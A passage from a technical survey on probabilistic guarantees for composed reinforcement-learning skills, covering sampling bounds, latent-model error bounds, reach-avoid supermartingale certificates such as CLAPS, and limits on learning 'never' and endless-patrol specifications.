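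A skill with a high average success rate can still fail often from a few entry states, such as the corner by the coffee machine. Random starts may also give the wrong average. In the ball labyrinth, a skill finishes as soon as the ball is within half a metre of a given point and moving no faster than half a metre per second. The ball therefore usually starts the next skill at the edge of the entry region or close to the speed limit, while random starts are mostly well inside both limits.

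DiRL samples from the states where the previous skill ends. This gives the right average success rate for that order of skills, but the measured rates still contain sampling error.

### How much sampling error costs

Suppose three skills run in sequence. Each succeeds in 980 of 1,000 test runs that start from its own handoff distribution. The product of the measured rates is 0.98³, or about 0.941.

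Any of the true rates could be lower. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a skill succeeds in a fraction p̂ of n independent runs, then with confidence 1 − δ its true rate is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For all three bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, we can give each one δ = 0.05/3. The margin is then √(ln 60 / 2000), or about 0.045, so each true rate is at least 0.935. The product of these bounds is about 0.817, far below 0.941.

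Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it doesn't use the fact that measured rates vary less when the true rate is close to 1. Exact binomial bounds do. We can also compare both with a test of the whole sequence, again at 95% confidence:

| Test | Measured | Hoeffding bound | exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| three skills, 1,000 runs each | 0.941 | 0.817 | 0.908 |
| whole sequence, 1,000 runs | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.927 |

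Testing the whole sequence of skills gives a better bound for about the same number of steps. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses complete runs to estimate the probability that a fixed set of policies for several agents satisfies a formula, and the same runs can be reused for other formulas. The margin is proportional to 1/√n for n runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

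Testing the skills separately gives a wider margin, so it is worthwhile only if the designer can reuse the results in other sequences. The worst-case condition was meant to allow this reuse.

The labyrinth tests also had too few runs to establish the 0.95 target. Even if each of the five skills on the final route had succeeded in all 300 of its runs, the product of their exact lower bounds would have been only 0.926 at 95% confidence. To reach 0.95, each skill would have needed about 450 runs without a failure.

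The algorithm tests its skills again after each round of training and stops as soon as the predicted rate passes the target, so selection favours overestimates, as it does in DiRL's search. A fresh test after training corrects this. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses such a test for single robot policies. Its method starts verification from scratch whenever the policy changes, and its guarantee applies only to the final policy that passes.

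### What a worst-case claim would need

Runs from random entry states, however many, can't rule out a rare state from which the skill fails, so a claim about every entry state needs a further assumption. After 299 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 1%. But the skill might still fail from just under 1% of entry states, and the previous skill might always end in one of them.

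The simplest case is when there are few enough entry states to test each one. If each of the three skills has 100 entry states, testing every state 1,000 times takes 300,000 runs. The Hoeffding margin rises from 0.045 to 0.066 because 300 bounds have to hold at once.

In a continuous space, the designer could assume that the success rate changes gradually with the starting position. If it changes by at most 0.4 per metre, and every entry state is within 5 centimetres of a tested one, the success rate from untested states is at most another 0.02 lower. But the designer has to justify the figure of 0.4, and next to a ledge, a few centimetres may decide whether the robot falls.

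A weaker assumption is that no starting state is more than C times as likely in the real handoff as in the tests. The real failure rate is then at most C times the tested one. For example, if the tested failure rate is 2% and C = 5, the real rate is at most 10%. This bound covers every order of skills that respects the limit, but it isn't a worst-case claim. If the tests sample a whole region uniformly and the previous skill always stops exactly on the region's edge, no finite C satisfies the assumption.

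Coverage also matters outside robotics. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. This often improved performance on the single operations but gave little or no gain on tasks that chained them. They attribute the small gains on chained tasks partly to errors that build up and partly to intermediate states that the single-operation training may not have covered.

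The remaining option is to know how the environment behaves. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that if the dynamics are known, or can be conservatively approximated, a verifier can check whether any run from a set of starting states reaches an unsafe state. The computation becomes much harder as the number of steps and state variables grows.

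### Learning a small model of each room

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number p with a learned model. The designer provides a map of rooms and the doors between them, but what happens inside a room is known only through a simulator. For each room and door, the agent learns a reach-avoid skill for leaving through that door without entering a bad state. Whenever the agent enters a room, a planner chooses which door it should leave through.

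The environment is too large to analyse directly, so the agent also learns a latent model, a much smaller MDP that approximates the environment. An embedding function maps each environment state to one of finitely many latent states, and a learned transition function predicts the next latent state. The policy takes only the latent state as input. Training alternates between improving the policy by deep Q-learning and improving the latent model. A standard algorithm can then calculate exactly how well the policy performs in the latent model.

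The result is useful only if the latent model is accurate. Delgrange and colleagues measure its error by the transition loss L. At each step, they compare the true probabilities of the next latent state with the predicted ones, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. L is the average of this distance over the states the policy visits. They prove that

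|real value − latent value| ≤ L × (average episode length) / (1 − γ).

Here, "value" is the discounted probability of success, where a success after T steps counts as γᵀ. The theorem assumes that every episode eventually ends and resets, and that the embedding never gives a target state or a bad state the same representation as a state of any other kind.

The agent can't calculate L without knowing the true probabilities, but it can estimate an upper bound. After each simulated step, it records the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that came next. The estimate is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independently sampled steps are enough to be 95% confident that L is no more than 0.01 above the estimate. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means it holds up to a stated error with a stated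 confidence.

In a random environment, the estimate is too high even with unlimited data. Suppose a forklift turns left or right with equal probability. A perfect latent model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5, although the true loss is zero.

### Why the planner has to remember a door

The planner chooses doors by solving another small MDP, whose size depends on the map and not on the rooms. Its states are the doors through which the agent can enter a room, and its actions are the possible exits. The probability that an action succeeds is the expected discounted value of the corresponding skill from where the agent arrives. Multiplying these values along a route gives the right discount, because if the agent leaves one room after i steps and the next after j, the discount for the whole route is γⁱ × γʲ = γⁱ⁺ʲ.

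The planner needs to store the door through which the agent entered the room, because the best exit may depend on it. Suppose a room has a pit just inside its west door. The skill for the east exit succeeds 95% of the time when the agent enters from the south, but only 10% when it enters from the west. A planner that tracked only the current room would have to choose the same exit in both cases. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, for a given set of skills, an optimal plan needs no further memory.

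This treats handoffs more precisely than using a single p for each skill, because the success rate can differ between doors. It still assumes that the distribution of arrival states depends only on the door. In the experiments, opponents move between rooms and the agent carries its injuries from one room to the next, so the arrival state can also depend on earlier rooms.

### From the rooms to the whole building

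The agent practises in each room separately. During the real task, it enters through particular doors and may visit some states much more often than in training. The loss measured in training might then be misleading.

Another theorem deals with this shift. It bounds the difference between the planner's predicted value and the real one by

(L_entry + K × L_rooms) × (average episode length) / (1 − γ),

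where L_entry is the error in predicting arrival states and L_rooms is the average transition loss over the rooms and exits the planner uses. The theorem requires coverage: the states the agent visits in a room during the task must also be ones it can visit while training there.

Delgrange and colleagues prove that a suitable constant K exists but don't give its value. It can be large, because coverage doesn't require the agent to visit a state often. Suppose the latent model is wrong in only one state, which accounts for 1% of the steps in training but almost every step during the task. K then has to be about 100.

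Even without K, the bound is too large to be useful in the experiments. The estimated losses for the four exit directions were between 0.48 and 0.78 in a grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in the video game Doom. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the loss by 100, so the bound is at least 32 even for one-step episodes, although two values can't differ by more than 1. For episodes of 50 steps, a bound of 0.1 would require a loss of 0.00002. Estimating a loss to that precision with Hoeffding's inequality would take almost 4 billion steps.

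### Predicted and observed values

In both environments, an agent had to cross several rooms to a distant target while avoiding moving opponents. Ordinary deep Q-learning made little progress in the nine-room grid world, even with shaped rewards. The new method trained only four policies, one for each exit direction, and used them in every room. Delgrange and colleagues then added rooms and opponents without retraining the policies:

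| Environment | Observed success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 opponents | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
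| Doom, 14 opponents | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The last two columns should agree. They nearly do in Doom, where the largest error is about a quarter. In the grid world, every prediction was too high, by a factor of almost 2 in the first row and more than 40 in the second. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed discounted value and the observed success rate. This test is weak when the range between those two values is wide, and in the second row it runs from 0.01 to 0.70.

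The second row also shows that a discounted value can be a poor guide to the chance of success. The agent reached its target 70% of the time, but its value was only 0.01, about what we would expect if each success took 420 steps. The success rates don't show how many of the failed runs ended in an attack and how many ran out of time.

The Doom results are good evidence that a latent model can predict how well a new combination of skills will work. But that evidence comes entirely from running the combination and comparing the results, since the bound would have allowed any value between 0 and 1.

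## Proving bounds with certificates instead of samples

In a continuous space, test runs alone can't establish how well a skill works from its worst starting state, but a designer who knows the environment's dynamics can prove a bound. The proof is a certificate, a function on states whose properties a computer can check. Žikelić and colleagues train a certificate along with each skill and multiply the resulting bounds along a path of subtasks.

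### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Their certificate comes from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* and is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function V that assigns each state a number, which we can think of as a level of danger. For some λ greater than 1, it must meet four conditions:

- **Nonnegativity:** V is never below 0.
- **Start:** V is at most 1 in every state where the skill may start.
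- **Safety:** V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- **Expected decrease:** wherever V is below λ and the run has not reached the target, the average value of V after the next step is lower than the current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

Take the slippery cell from the first example, where each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.90, keeps the robot in place with probability 0.08 and sends it onto a decoration with probability 0.02. Let V be 1 in the cell, 0 at the target just beyond it and 45 on the decoration. After one attempt, the average value of V is

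0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 45 = 0.98.

This is 0.02 lower than before, so all four conditions hold with λ = 45 and ε = 0.02.

V behaves like the money of a gambler whose game loses on average. The gambler starts with at most 1, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching the target or holding at least λ. If the probability of ever holding at least λ is q, the gambler's average final holding is at least qλ. That average can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/λ. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, so the probability of entering one before reaching the target is also at most 1/λ.

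The run must also reach the target eventually. While it is outside the target and V is below λ, V falls by at least ε per step on average. Since V starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, this phase lasts at most 1/ε steps on average. With probability 1, the run therefore either reaches the target or enters a state where V is at least λ, and so

reach-avoid probability ≥ 1 − 1/λ.

For the slippery cell, this gives a bound of 1 − 1/45, or 0.9778, and the true probability is 0.9783. The designer needs λ = 20 to certify 95% and λ = 100 to certify 99%. The method can't certify 100% when there is something to avoid, because λ would have to be infinite.

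If the designer removes the target and allows ε to be 0, the same argument bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This covers clauses such as G ¬decoration. A robot that keeps crossing the slippery cell forever has no such certificate for any λ above 1, because it is certain to break something eventually.

### A tighter bound

Žikelić and colleagues improve the bound by accounting for the time V takes to rise from 1 to λ. Let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V, the most V can change per unit of distance, and let Δ be the length of the longest possible step. Each step changes V by at most L_V × Δ, so V takes at least N = ⌊(λ − 1) / (L_V × Δ)⌋ steps to reach λ.

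Suppose that the average value of V after each step is also at most r times its current value, for some r below 1. Then V / rᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far, doesn't rise on average either. When V first reaches λ, at least N steps have passed, so this ratio is at least λ / r^N. The gambler argument now gives

reach-avoid probability ≥ 1 − r^N / λ.

Every reach-avoid supermartingale satisfies the extra condition for some r, so the training method can stay the same. Žikelić and colleagues compare the two bounds for r = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1:

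| λ | 1 − 1/λ | tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.91820 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99866 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

The last two rows of the table describe certificates that can't exist. They require V to fall by 1% per step, which is about 1 when V is near 100, but with these constants V changes by at most 0.5 per step. Just outside the unsafe region, 1 − r can't be more than L_V × Δ / λ, so for large λ the factor r^N can't be much below 0.37. The best possible bound for λ = 100 is therefore about 0.996. That is a useful improvement on 0.99, but it falls short of the table's figure for λ = 100, which is almost as good as the earlier one for λ = 1,000. The gain also doesn't keep growing exponentially with λ, although the table suggests it does.

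### Training the policy and checking the certificate

Finding a suitable V by hand is hard, so the 2023 method represents both the policy and the certificate as neural networks. It first trains the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. It then repeats these steps:

1. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states.
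2. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space, using a grid.
3. If the check succeeds, the method returns the policy and its bound. Otherwise, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the learner's set and makes the grid finer.

The verifier can't test infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of them and requires a margin at each grid point. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. At each grid point, the average value of V must fall by more than τK in one step, where K is computed from the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. These functions can't change enough between grid points to cancel the decrease. For the start and safety conditions, the verifier bounds V over entire grid cells. It also divides the possible disturbances into cells to get an upper bound on the average value of V after a step.

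Checking a certificate on a grid takes many points. The required spacing depends on K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1), where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. If L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, then K = 25. For a certificate that falls by 0.1 per step, the mesh size τ must then be below 0.004. A 3-by-3 square needs about 560,000 grid points, and four state variables with the same range need about 5 trillion.

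The experiments used three small tasks, each with a three-hour limit. The method certified bounds of 93.3% for a system with two state variables, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding two obstacles. In a further test, which started from policies with much less initial training, the method found no valid certificate for any task when the policies were fixed. When it could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% on the first task and 80.9% on obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. So the certificate can help repair a policy, provided the policy is already reasonably good.

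High thresholds make the check harder because V has to rise more steeply between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If the two sets are 0.2 apart, a 99% bound needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 495, and a 99.9999% bound needs about 5 million. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which lowers these minimums to 23 and 69. In one of their examples, with a threshold of 99.99%, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They combined this method with better estimates of the networks' Lipschitz constants and verified bounds as high as 99.9999%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains policies and certificates jointly, but for continuous-time systems.

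### CLAPS: one certificate per edge

CLAPS, the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues, applies this method to the abstract graph of a SPECTRL formula. The designer sets a target probability for the whole task, and CLAPS makes a forward pass over the graph:

1. It sorts the regions so that every edge leads from an earlier region to a later one, and gives the start region a probability of 1.
2. For each later region, it considers the incoming edges but skips those from regions whose certified probability is already below the target. Further multiplication could only lower it.
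3. For each remaining edge, it trains a skill with a certificate and searches for the highest probability it can certify.
4. It multiplies this by the certified probability of the region where the edge starts, and keeps the best product for the new region.

If the final region's probability meets the target, CLAPS returns the sequence of skills that produced it.

The test environment, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is DiRL's nine-room floor plan with a random disturbance at every step. The agent starts in room (0,0), at the bottom left, and has to reach room (2,2), at the top right, without touching certain walls. Each region in the graph is a small square at the centre of a room. CLAPS certified nine edges, and the forward pass combines them as follows:

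| Room | Certified routes | Best bound |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | from (0,0): 75.1% | 75.1% |
| (2,0) | from (0,0): 57.7%; from (1,0): 75.1% × 71.4% = 53.6% | 57.7% |
| (0,1) | from (0,0): 72.3% | 72.3% |
| (1,1) | from (0,1): 72.3% × 72.2% | 52.2% |
| (1,2) | from (1,1): 52.2% × 73.3% | 38.3% |
| (2,1) | from (0,1): 72.3% × 61.5% = 44.5%; from (1,2): 38.3% × 68.5% = 26.2% | 44.5% |
| (2,2) | from (2,1): 44.5% × 74.5% | 33.1% |

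Žikelić and colleagues report 33.0%, and the small difference comes from rounding. The route has three edges: (0,0) to (0,1), (0,1) to (2,1), and (2,1) to (2,2). CLAPS could not certify a way onward from the bottom-right room, (2,0), which ruled out the simpler-looking route through it.

They also tried to certify a single policy for the whole task. That policy occasionally collided with a wall, and the search for a certificate timed out without establishing any bound. Splitting the task therefore made a weak guarantee possible.

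### Why the handoff distribution doesn't matter

Unlike DiRL, CLAPS doesn't have to test each skill from the states where the previous one ends, because its start condition requires V to be at most 1 throughout the skill's start region. The bound therefore holds from every state in that region. Neary and colleagues needed this worst-case condition but could only estimate it. For example, the second skill succeeds with probability at least 61.5% wherever the agent enters room (0,1)'s central square, so the product is valid for every handoff distribution.

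The earlier delivery skill succeeds 99% of the time from the corridor but 20% of the time from the corner by the coffee machine, so it can't get a certificate above 20% if its start region includes both places. If the designer retrains one skill, the other skills' certificates remain valid as long as the regions and the dynamics stay the same.

The start region has to cover every state variable, including speed. If a car can enter a region at any speed, the next certificate must hold for all speeds, even if the car usually arrives slowly.

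### A valid bound can be far too low

The 33% is a lower bound on how often the agent succeeds, not an estimate. In the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plot, the agent never hits a wall while using the three skills. They don't report a success rate, but it could be much higher than 33%. If each skill succeeded 99% of the time, the agent would complete the whole route about 97% of the time.

Part of the gap can come from the choice of V. In the slippery cell, a V of 10 on the decoration also meets every condition but proves only 90% instead of 97.8%. The verifier can also reject a valid certificate because its safety margins are too large. The bound has to cover the worst starting state, even if the agent rarely visits it. These losses multiply along the route.

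With sampling, about 300 runs of the full route without a failure would support a much higher bound of 99%, but only at 95% confidence and for the tested distribution of starting states. The certificate has no sampling error, covers every starting state and needs no time limit. However, it guarantees only a 33% chance of success, so the robot could fail up to 67% of the time, including by hitting a wall. That would not justify using it near anything fragile.

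Longer tasks need stronger certificates for each skill. With the simple bound, certifying one skill at 95% requires λ = 20. Certifying a sequence of equally reliable skills at 95% overall requires a λ of about 59 for each skill if there are three, and about 195 if there are ten. The logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues should be especially useful for such sequences because they keep the Lipschitz constants manageable at high thresholds.

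### What the designer has to know

The proof requires a closed and bounded state space and a model of the dynamics, including a Lipschitz constant and the distribution of the disturbances. CLAPS had a limit of four hours per edge, so certifying nine edges could take up to 36 hours, not counting time spent on edges that failed. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the Nine Rooms agent has only two. These requirements rule out many of the learned skills in earlier sections, such as those that act on camera images.

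The guarantee also applies only to the model. If the model leaves out loose gravel, the certificate does not cover how the robot will drive on it. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It looks for guarantees that can be kept after a system's dynamics change, instead of certifying everything again.

Deterministic systems are easier to compose. If a verifier proves that every run from region A reaches region B safely, and that every run from B reaches C safely, then every run from A reaches C safely, and the result stays certain however many proofs are chained. With probabilistic certificates the bound weakens at each step, so ten certificates of 95% guarantee only about 60% overall. Žikelić and colleagues cite two methods for verifying combined neural network controllers in deterministic systems, by Ivanov and colleagues (2021) and by Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022). The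 second also requires linear dynamics.

But a proof about every possible run fails if even one run can violate the specification. It would fail at the slippery cell because the robot might slip onto the decoration, although 97.8% of crossings succeed. For such environments, the designer needs a bound on the probability of failure.

### Certificates for richer formulas

CLAPS handles only SPECTRL, which excludes tasks such as patrolling forever. Two papers extend certificates that bound probabilities to all ω-regular specifications, which include every LTL formula. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) gives both lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction probability. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) includes an algorithm for finding certificates and policies, but it requires polynomial dynamics.

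*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) suggests getting the certificate from reinforcement learning itself. The paper proves that if a policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1, its value function yields a certificate of this, given suitable rewards and a bound on certain waiting times. In one of the reward designs, the agent earns 1 per step once it has finished a task and can no longer violate it. The certificate is then the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), minus the value of the current state.

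Suppose each action is certain to move a robot one step closer to its goal, and γ = 0.9. The certificate is then 2.71 at three steps from the goal, 1.9 at two, 1 at one and 0 at the goal, so it falls at every step, as required. But at 100 steps from the goal, it falls by only 0.00003 per step, so even a small error in a learned value function could make the check fail.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid where a third of moves slip sideways. They used eight formulas, including "eventually reach b and never enter h", which has the same form as an avoidance clause that never expires. For each formula, they compared a policy that satisfies it with probability 1 with one that doesn't. The certificates were valid for all eight satisfying policies and for none of the others. But they calculated the value functions exactly from a known model, so the experiment tested the theorem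 but not whether learned values are accurate enough.

Their certificates can also only prove that a policy satisfies its formula with probability 1. The check failed in the same way for a policy that satisfied its formula 83% of the time and for one that did so only 2% of the time. It would also reject any policy that has to cross the slippery cell. Abate and colleagues leave continuous spaces with neural networks to future work and report that no data-driven method yet finds supermartingale certificates for ω-regular specifications in general.

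## Tasks without an end: what cannot be guaranteed

Most of the bounds so far are for tasks that finish. A security robot might instead have to patrol rooms A and B for as long as it exists and never break a decoration:

G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬decoration.

On a task without an end, even a very reliable skill may be certain to fail eventually, and finite practice may not reveal whether it will.

### Repeating a small risk

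Suppose the robot has at least a 1% chance of breaking a decoration on each round of the patrol, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The probability of n clean rounds is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 rounds, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. At one round every 15 minutes, the robot makes 100 rounds in just over a day. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the robot satisfies the formula with probability zero.

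The words "whatever happened in earlier rounds" are essential. Suppose one robot in a hundred has a fault that makes it break something in every round, and the other 99 never break anything. A robot picked at random has a 1% risk of breaking something in its first round, but a 99% chance of never breaking anything. The risk also has to stay above some fixed level. If it starts at 1% and halves every round, the chance of ever breaking something is at most 2%.

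A lower bound on each round's safety, unlike a positive lower bound on its risk, does not imply that the robot will eventually fail. If we know only that each round is safe with probability *at least* 99%, the guarantee is 37% for 100 rounds and zero for an endless patrol. The guarantee gets worse with more rounds even if the robot is perfectly safe.

### A set the robot can never leave

Some guarantees hold for any number of repetitions. Suppose both rooms are in a wing without decorations, and in every cell of the wing the robot has actions that can't take it outside, even if it slips. If it uses only those actions, it stays in the wing with probability 1 on each repetition, and so with probability 1ⁿ = 1 over n repetitions. If these actions also let it get from any cell in the wing to any other, it can keep visiting both rooms forever. A set of states and actions that the robot can't leave,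 and within which it can get from any state to any other, is called an end component.

For finite MDPs, this idea gives the best satisfaction probability of any LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard method, which works on the product MDP. The method first finds the states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1. The best satisfaction probability is then the highest probability of reaching one of them.

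As with the coffee deliveries, crossing the slippery cell once, on the way to the wing, gives a 0.978 probability of satisfying the specification, but crossing it in every round reduces that probability to zero. A designer who can't remove a risk should therefore try to keep it out of the part of the task that repeats.

Whether success is certain from a state depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A designer who knows the possible transitions can therefore find the safe set without measuring probabilities. But a one-in-a-million slip is enough to make the set unsafe, and a learner might practise for a very long time without seeing it.

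### Two buildings that look the same

Yang and colleagues formalized this difficulty as a theorem about PAC learning. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy within ε of the best one after a limited number of samples. The limit may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

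The counterexample is a pair of small MDPs, which we can picture as two buildings. In each, the robot starts in a corridor with two buttons. In the first building, each press of button 1 has a small probability p of taking the robot to a room h, and each press of button 2 has the same probability of dropping it into a pit q. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped. The robot can't leave h or q in either building.

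For "eventually h", always pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1, and always pressing the wrong one succeeds with probability 0. The same is true for "never q". The impossibility argument has three steps:

1. With probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, nothing happens in N practice presses.
2. The learner then has the same data in both buildings, so it must choose its policy in the same way. For ε below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both buildings. In at least one building, the learner therefore fails with probability at least one half.
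3. To keep the overall failure probability at δ or less, ½(1 − p)ᴺ must be at most δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 161 presses if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, the learner can't determine when it has practised enough, even if it can restart from any state.

The same argument applies to any formula whose truth can remain undecided forever. An endless patrol that never breaks a decoration satisfies the patrol formula, but breaking one after any number of rounds would violate it. Yang and colleagues use such traces to label the states of two similar MDPs so that the formula is true exactly when the robot reaches h. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps always determine whether it is true.

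Besides patrols, this excludes "no decoration until delivered", which isn't finitary because it sets no deadline for the delivery. Adding a deadline of 1,000 steps makes it learnable.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on the button example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples to reliably find a near-optimal policy as p got smaller.

### A tiny modelling error can reverse the best plan

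A learner's estimates of the transition probabilities will always be slightly wrong. An objective is robust if, when these errors are small enough, the best policy in the estimated model is still nearly the best in the real environment. Discounted reward is robust, but Alur and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work, in which a plain "never" clause is not robust.

In an office version of it, the robot can stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or leave, which is certain to break a decoration. Now suppose its model is wrong by 0.001. In the model, each step of staying has a 0.001 chance of breaking something, and leaving has a 0.001 chance of taking the robot to a room where it is safe forever. The two plans then have these probabilities of never breaking anything:

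| Plan | real environment | slightly wrong model | model, first 100 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | **1** | 0 | **0.905** |
| leave | 0 | **0.001** | 0.001 |

The robot plans with the model, so it leaves and breaks the decoration. Reducing the error doesn't help, because any positive risk per step makes staying forever worthless in the model. With a limit of 100 steps, the robot would have made the right choice.

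Alur and colleagues also prove that no discounted reward can replace "eventually" or "never" in every environment. Suppose one action takes the agent straight to its goal and another takes it to a waiting room that it can never leave. A correct reward must favour the first action by some margin. Now change the probabilities slightly, so that the first action sometimes fails permanently and the waiting room leads to the goal with a tiny probability per step. The second action is now certain to reach the goal eventually, but the wait can be so long that its discounted value is almost the same as that of waiting forever. The reward therefore still favours the first action, even though only the second is certain to succeed.

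This result holds for any discount factor below 1 and even for rewards that depend on the whole history.

### What practice can show about a "never" clause

These theorems don't imply that learners usually fail. In an environment where slips are either common or impossible, a learner may find the best policy quickly, but it never reaches a point where it can stop and justifiably claim that its policy is nearly optimal.

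Testing a fixed policy has a similar limit. Suppose a robot takes a million steps without breaking anything, and its risk is the same at every step. With 95% confidence, that risk is below about three in a million. Over a 1,000-step shift, the probability of breaking something is then below 0.3%, which may be good enough. The test gives no guarantee for an endless run, because it cannot rule out a risk of one in a billion per step, and even that risk makes a violation certain eventually.

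"Never during this shift" is therefore a claim that practice can support, while "never" also needs an argument that certain transitions are impossible.

### Knowing which transitions are possible

One reply is to assume that the learner knows the structure of the environment, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability. The learner can then easily tell the two buildings apart. If some policy avoids the hazard with probability 1, the learner can find that policy without any practice.

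Knowing which transitions are possible doesn't always determine the best choice, though. Suppose one button leads to h with probability p and to the pit with probability 2p, while the other reverses these probabilities. The better button succeeds two times in three and the worse one once in three, but both have the same possible transitions, so the learner still has to wait for rare events to find out which is better.

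A 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu requires knowledge of the MDP's structure, according to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023). Yang and colleagues add that the algorithm's guarantee depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

### Knowing the smallest probability

Another assumption is that every nonzero transition probability is at least some known value, such as 0.01. If an outcome has not occurred after enough tries, the learner can conclude, at a chosen confidence level, that it is impossible.

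The office grid has 108 cells and four moves, giving 432 cell-move pairs. To be 95% confident that no pair has a hidden way out of a supposedly safe set, the robot must try each one 902 times, or about 390,000 tries in total. This confidence depends on the assumed lower bound on exit probabilities being correct. If one pair leads out of the set with probability 0.0001, the robot has a 91% chance of missing the exit in 902 tries.

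Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use such a bound to learn the structure of the environment. They then reduce the formula to a reach-avoid task and learn a policy for it over many episodes. An episode's regret is the difference between the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula and the probability under the policy used. They prove that, with high confidence, the total regret over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average regret tends to zero. A user can stop when the bound on the average is small enough.

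### Knowing how soon the long run begins

Perez and colleagues replace the smallest probability with a bound on the recurrence time. Under a fixed policy in a finite environment, the robot eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time T is the shortest time in which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the robot visits every state of such a set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all policies that choose one fixed action in each state. The robot's behaviour over T steps is usually a good guide to what it will do forever.

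Their algorithm, ω-PAC, repeats four steps:

1. It marks each state and action as known once the agent has tried the pair k times.
2. It builds a model from the observed frequencies, in which every unknown action leads to guaranteed success.
3. It computes the best policy in this model and runs it for T steps from the start.
4. It stops when the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best one. The number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it can still be very large.

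In one test, an agent had to visit two cells of a small grid forever without getting stuck in a trap. The product MDP had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k gives about 71 million tries per state-action pair, or up to 3.4 billion in total. This guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. In practice, each run took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw none end with a suboptimal policy.

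Knowing the smallest probability also gives a bound on T, but a very loose one. With 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the actual T is 19 steps.

None of this protects the decorations during learning. Until the robot has tried stepping onto a decoration often enough, step 2 assumes that doing so guarantees success. The method of Majumdar and colleagues is also optimistic about unknowns, so both methods are better suited to a simulator than to a physical robot.

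### Making the distant future count less

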